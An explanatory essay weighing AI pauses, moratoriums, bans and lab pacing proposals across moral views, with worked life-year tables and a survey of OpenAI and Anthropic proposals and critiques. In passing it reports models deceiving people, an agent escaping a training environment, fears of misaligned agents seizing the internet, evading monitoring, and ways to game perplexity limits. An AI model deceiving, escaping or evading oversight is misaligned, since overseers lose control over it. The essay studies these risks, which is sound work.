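The same delay can seem worthwhile on one moral view and a bad mistake on another. Suppose AI will kill everyone today unless governments choose one of three options. Option A is to postpone the catastrophe by 20 years, after which everyone still alive dies. Option B is to launch AI today that might be safe, with a 10% chance of ending the risk for good. If the attempt fails, everyone dies. Option C is to wait 20 years and then make the same attempt with the same chance of success.

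### The same three options on each view

| | A: postpone | B: try now | C: wait, then try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years per living person, if success brings no longer lives | 15.7 | 4 | 18.2 |
| Life-years per living person, if success brings 1,400-year lives | 15.7 | 140 | 100.7 |
| 1,400-year lives, discounted at 3% a year | 12.1 | 3.3 | 13.2 |
| Total view, in years of civilisation | 20 | 10,000 | 10,020 |

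The figures for living people use the constant death rate of 2.5% a year. Under option A, the average person lives for 15.7 of the 20 years, because 39% of people die of other causes before the 20 years end. Option B is worth a tenth of what success would bring. Option C is worth the value of A plus 61% of the value of B, because 61% of people live to see the attempt. On the total view, success is worth 100,000 years of civilisation like today's.

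C beats A everywhere in the table because it postpones the catastrophe by the same amount and adds a last chance at the end. If everyone is about to die in year 20 anyway, people lose nothing by taking that chance. It is harder to decide whether to try now.

If success would not lengthen lives, trying now (B) is a terrible bet, because it gives everyone only a 10% chance of keeping their next 40 years. If success would bring 1,400-year lives, B becomes the best option. Waiting (C) then gives the average person 15.7 more ordinary years but loses 55 expected years, because 39% of people die before the attempt and cannot benefit from it. B beats A if success brings more than 157 years of life, and beats C if it brings more than 400.

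This reversal comes from a forecast about medicine, so two people with the same values could disagree about it. Someone who thinks a successful launch would bring either 1,400-year lives or nothing should prefer B to C if they think the chance of the long lives is above about 26%.

Discounting future years reverses the ranking of the options again. At 3% a year, a 10% chance of a 1,400-year life is worth only 3.3 discounted years. The next 20 years keep most of their value, so both kinds of waiting are better than trying now.

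On the total view, A drops to last place and B comes close to C. Deaths during the wait no longer count against waiting, because people born later enjoy AI's benefits instead. C therefore keeps the full 10,000 years that the attempt is worth and adds 20 more, which puts it only 0.2% ahead of B.

Assuming a constant death rate undervalues waiting when the reward is 1,400 years of life. With realistic death rates, roughly 80% of people survive to year 20. C is then worth about 131 life-years and B is still worth 140, so most of the gap between them disappears.

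### If waiting changes the odds

These figures hold the chance of success at 10% for 20 years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and objects to treating it as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

If success would let people live 1,400 years, waiting 20 years is better than trying now as long as it raises the chance of success to at least 14.6%, or about 10.8% with realistic death rates. If success would not lengthen lives, or if people discount the future at 3%, waiting is better even if it eliminates any chance of success, because A is already better than B.

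On the total view, the comparison depends almost entirely on how the chance of success changes. If safety research raises it to 15%, C is worth 15,020 years. If it falls to 9.98%, C and B are worth the same. A 0.2% risk that some other disaster ends humanity during the wait would also cancel C's advantage. At the background risk of 0.1% a year in Binder's model of AI deployment, waiting would lose about 200 years of civilisation, ten times as many as the postponement adds.

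### Pauses, moratoriums and bans

A short pause late in development is option C with a shorter wait, during which researchers can study the finished system. It is the second half of Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which he defends by considering only the interests of existing people. For people who hope to live 1,400 years, a five-year pause needs to raise the chance of success only from 10% to about 11% to be worthwhile.

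Bostrom also thinks a decision can make the most difference at the end of development. Technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine when the system is ready, but company leaders or governments may be able to choose how long to hold it back. He would still keep the pause fairly short, partly because nearly finished AI could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons or setting off a major war.

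"Swift to harbor" is harder to defend on the total view. Hurrying brings AI's benefits to more living people, but that matters little if the future is very long. The case for hurrying then depends on whether more time before the system exists would make it safer.

A long moratorium suits the total view much better than a person-affecting view, provided that researchers use it to improve the odds of avoiding catastrophe. On a person-affecting view, it makes sense mainly if people can expect to outlive it. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then reasonably wait 50 years for AI, because they would be no more likely to die during the wait than they are over ten years now.

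The start date of a pause also matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. He compares studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a lot from them. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, a pause achieves the most if it starts when models are already strong and lets safety researchers keep working on them.

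*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats restraint as one of three things that safe development requires, along with progress in safety and the ability to judge how much risk a new capability carries. A moratorium provides only restraint. Without the other two, a catastrophe would be as likely after the moratorium as before it, and governments would have no way of knowing whether the odds had improved.

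A permanent ban gives up AI's benefits to avoid its risks. If it held, the average living person would have an ordinary 40 more years of life. That is more than any of the three options offers if success does not lengthen lives. The ban also gives the best result with discounting, at 18.2 years. Without discounting, though, it offers far less than the 140 years expected from trying now if success brings 1,400-year lives. Someone who counts only living people and expects that much from AI would therefore prefer a 90% risk of immediate death to a ban that worked perfectly.

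A ban that might collapse is also a form of postponement. If there is a 2% chance each year that it collapses and everyone dies, the ban adds 50 years to civilisation's expected future and 22 years to the average living person's life expectancy. On the total view, it is worth more than option B only if the chance of collapse is below 0.01% a year, which implies that the ban would last more than 10,000 years on average. No government or treaty has lasted nearly that long, so a ban is easier to defend as a way of reaching some other kind of safety.

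The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares seem to have something like that in mind. According to Bostrom, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes that nations enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no time limit, yet they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to guide the world through it.

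Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built now would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, their case against launching soon hardly depends on which moral view one takes. If the chance of success in the example falls from 10% to 1%, waiting before trying beats trying now in all four calculations, even with 1,400-year lives. Their dispute with Bostrom is then mostly about the chance of success.

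### What the companies propose

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for "extreme caution". According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He argued that further scaling should depend on showing that models remain safe and under human control, but he did not announce a slowdown.

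Pachocki followed this in November by proposing common limits. Laboratories would agree not to cross each limit until they had met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would be based partly on a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score usually means a stronger model.

Altman and Brockman then backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would limit how capable superintelligence can be relative to people, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin reports, the proposal includes no starting level, no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI says that it paused training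 and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

This is option C, except that the wait ends when a condition is met rather than on a set date, so it should adapt to good or bad news about safety better than a fixed pause would. It could also last any length of time, so nobody can say yet how many life-years it would add.

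The moral case for delay is about human control. Altman and Brockman want AI to "maximize human empowerment". In their essay, which Reece (2026) quotes in *Today's AI safety posts*, they warn that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This reason for delay fits best with the idea that a delay can make the lasting future better. It has little to do with the years a delay adds, and it would hold even if nobody expected AI to kill anyone.

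In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published Anthropic's own figures in response. He shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but sees three drawbacks in relying on pretraining scores. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

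One drawback is that the scores don't measure what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, but Anthropic rates their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a better pretraining score than o3 but a lower capability rating (137 against 149), so a limit on pretraining would have stopped the weaker model first.

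Kaplan also thinks companies could worsen the score without weakening the model, and that a limit would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

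Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example of how to cheat a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but might miss subtler tricks. Larsen et al. still support the limits as a first standard that people could improve, but prefer other ways of slowing down.

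Even a limit that companies followed honestly might slow progress by less than half. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compares open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a year's worth of progress would take about 23 months under a limit (range 16 to 34). Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply exactly to those companies, because they would put more effort into everything else if they could no longer improve pretraining.

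Amodei wants to limit the speed of AI development. He worries that AI now does much of the work of building its successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he thinks people can build it safely. Medicine is prominent among those benefits, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. These reasons combine concern for people alive now with a judgement about which governments should control AI, and do not depend on choosing between a person-affecting view and the total view.

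Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei also mentions a period of 60 days or more, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company's wait could grow. Anthropic is separately delaying its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to Landymore.

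Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from the most dangerous AI. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then add 84 days, while waiting 60 days would add almost a year.

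If AI were certain to kill everyone at the end of that run, even an 84-day delay would give people alive today about 1.9 billion more life-years. But the actual delay would be shorter than the waits, because people and older models would continue AI research during them. On the total view, the two weeks matter only if researchers discover something that makes them hold back a dangerous model.

### How buying time goes wrong

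Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make a later one harder to get. The campaign could do harm before any pause begins. If campaigners call for a halt and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to them. The campaign could also turn violent, or lead AI companies to unite against it and push safety researchers aside. Bostrom allows that even a failed campaign might help, for instance by increasing funding for safety research.

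Once a pause starts, development may move underground, or to less careful developers and less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move it into the armed forces, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Early signs would include engineers and advanced chips moving to countries outside the agreement, and a shrinking gap between the companies that have paused and everyone else.

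How much this matters depends on the moral view. Suppose that under option C there is a 20% chance that a careless developer launches in year ten with only a 5% chance of success. On the total view, the value of waiting then falls from 10,020 years to 9,018, and trying now becomes better. If success does not lengthen lives, the value of waiting falls only from 18.2 life-years to 16.6, which is still four times the value of trying now.

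Computing power and ideas can also accumulate during a pause, causing a jump in progress when the pause ends. What accumulates depends on the rule. Larsen and colleagues explain that a limit on perplexity leaves companies with better algorithms they haven't used. Competitors could get these algorithms through theft or leaks. If companies instead move computing power from AI research to other work, they could later move it back, and if they delay releases, they will have stronger models than the public does.

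Larsen and colleagues argue that this makes a delay harmful only if the damage from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. If governments lift the limits gradually, the leap may never happen. Bostrom adds that people would have had less practice living with weaker AI, and that in the extreme case dangerous models might eventually run on ordinary home computers, where nobody could control them.

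Accumulation should be visible to anyone with the right records. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how a company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. If total computing power grows fast while only a small share is withheld from research, and the withholding is easy to reverse, that would be a warning that the pause will end abruptly. Unused algorithms are harder to count, so inspectors would need to work inside the companies, as Amodei proposes.

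Other dangers may grow during a pause, including some that better AI might have helped to control. A pause could also cause a recession and make countries more hostile to one another. If such dangers doubled the death rate to 5% a year, option C with 1,400-year lives would be worth 64 life-years instead of 100.7. More frequent attacks using existing models, or rising death rates from war or disease, would be reasons to reconsider the length of a pause. But most ordinary deaths would not be evidence of a growing risk of extinction, which matters most on the total view.

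A temporary pause may also become permanent if governments keep extending it without ever deciding to ban AI. The clearest sign would be an extension for which nobody can say what has to happen before the pause ends, or what researchers have learned since the previous extension. Agencies set up to enforce a pause may come to depend on it for their budgets and powers.

Whether a permanent pause is a failure is a moral question. For people who hope to live for 1,400 years, a permanent pause that held would reduce the value of option C from 100.7 life-years to 40. With discounting, it would raise the value from 13.2 to 18.2. People who support a pause for different reasons could therefore disagree sharply over how to end it.

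### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Many people are unsure whether to count only the living and how much to care about the distant future. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. One response is to estimate how likely each moral view is to be right, multiply each option's value on that view by this probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

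Comparing ways of buying time requires a common unit. One more year of life for every living person adds as many life-years as one more year of civilisation at today's population, so the figures in the table can be put on one scale if a life-year matters equally on every view. People who hold different views may well reject that assumption, and there is no agreed way to compare how much is at stake on each view.

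With such a scale, the total view tends to decide the outcome even when it is unlikely to be right. Suppose waiting 20 years lowers the chance of success slightly, from 10% to 9.5%. Trying now is better by 480 years on the total view, while waiting is better by 9.9 years on the discounted person-affecting view. Someone who gives the total view more than about a 2% chance of being right should therefore try now. If success were worth a billion years, a chance of one in 500,000 would be enough.

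Another method prevents a view from dominating the decision just because its numbers are larger. On each view, the best option scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the others fall in between. C scores 1 and B scores 0 on the discounted view, while B scores 1 and C scores 0.95 on the total view. Waiting (C) now wins unless the total view has more than about a 95% chance of being right. How a person compares the views can thus matter far more than how much they believe each one. The scores also hide differences in stakes, since losing 10,000 years of civilisation can count for no more than losing ten discounted years of life.

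A moral parliament replaces the common scale with bargaining. Someone unsure which moral view is right imagines a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its chance of being right. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person follows the result. Suppose 45% of the seats go to delegates who count only the living and hope for 1,400-year lives, 35% to delegates who discount, and 20% to delegates for the total view. With the original odds, the last two groups vote for C, which beats B by 55 to 45. If waiting lowers the chance of success to 9.5%, the total view's delegates switch to B, which wins by 65 to 35.

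Bargaining can produce a better result than either vote. Suppose the delegates consider a five-year pause with enough safety research to raise the chance of success from 10% to 11%.

| | Try now | Five-year pause, 11% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Living people only, 1,400-year lives | 140 | 140.6 |
| The same, discounted at 3% | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Total view | 10,000 | 11,005 |

Every delegate prefers this pause to trying now, although those who discount would like a longer one. Those delegates might accept the shorter pause in return for a promise not to launch if the research fails. Delegates who hope for long lives could ask for medical AI to be exempt. But the result depends on which offers and threats are allowed, and nobody has settled those rules.

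A more cautious rule is to avoid any option that is the worst on a view one takes seriously. In the original comparison, this leaves only C. A is the worst on the total view and for people who hope for 1,400-year lives, and B is the worst for everyone else. However much waiting lowers the chance of success, C does not become the worst option, because it can't be worse than A unless survival is bad. For a risk-averse person who thinks humanity's long future is too likely to be miserable, C ranks between A and B as long as the next 20 years are good. C is the worst only for someone who expects both those years and the long future to be bad.

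The rule does not account for how bad the worst option is, and its result depends on which options are on the list. If the list also included a reckless launch with a 1% chance of success, B would no longer be the worst on any view, although B itself would be unchanged. But a separate reason to prefer C when unsure is that during the 20 years, people can learn more about the odds, change their minds about whose lives count, and still choose to launch, none of which is possible after a failed launch.
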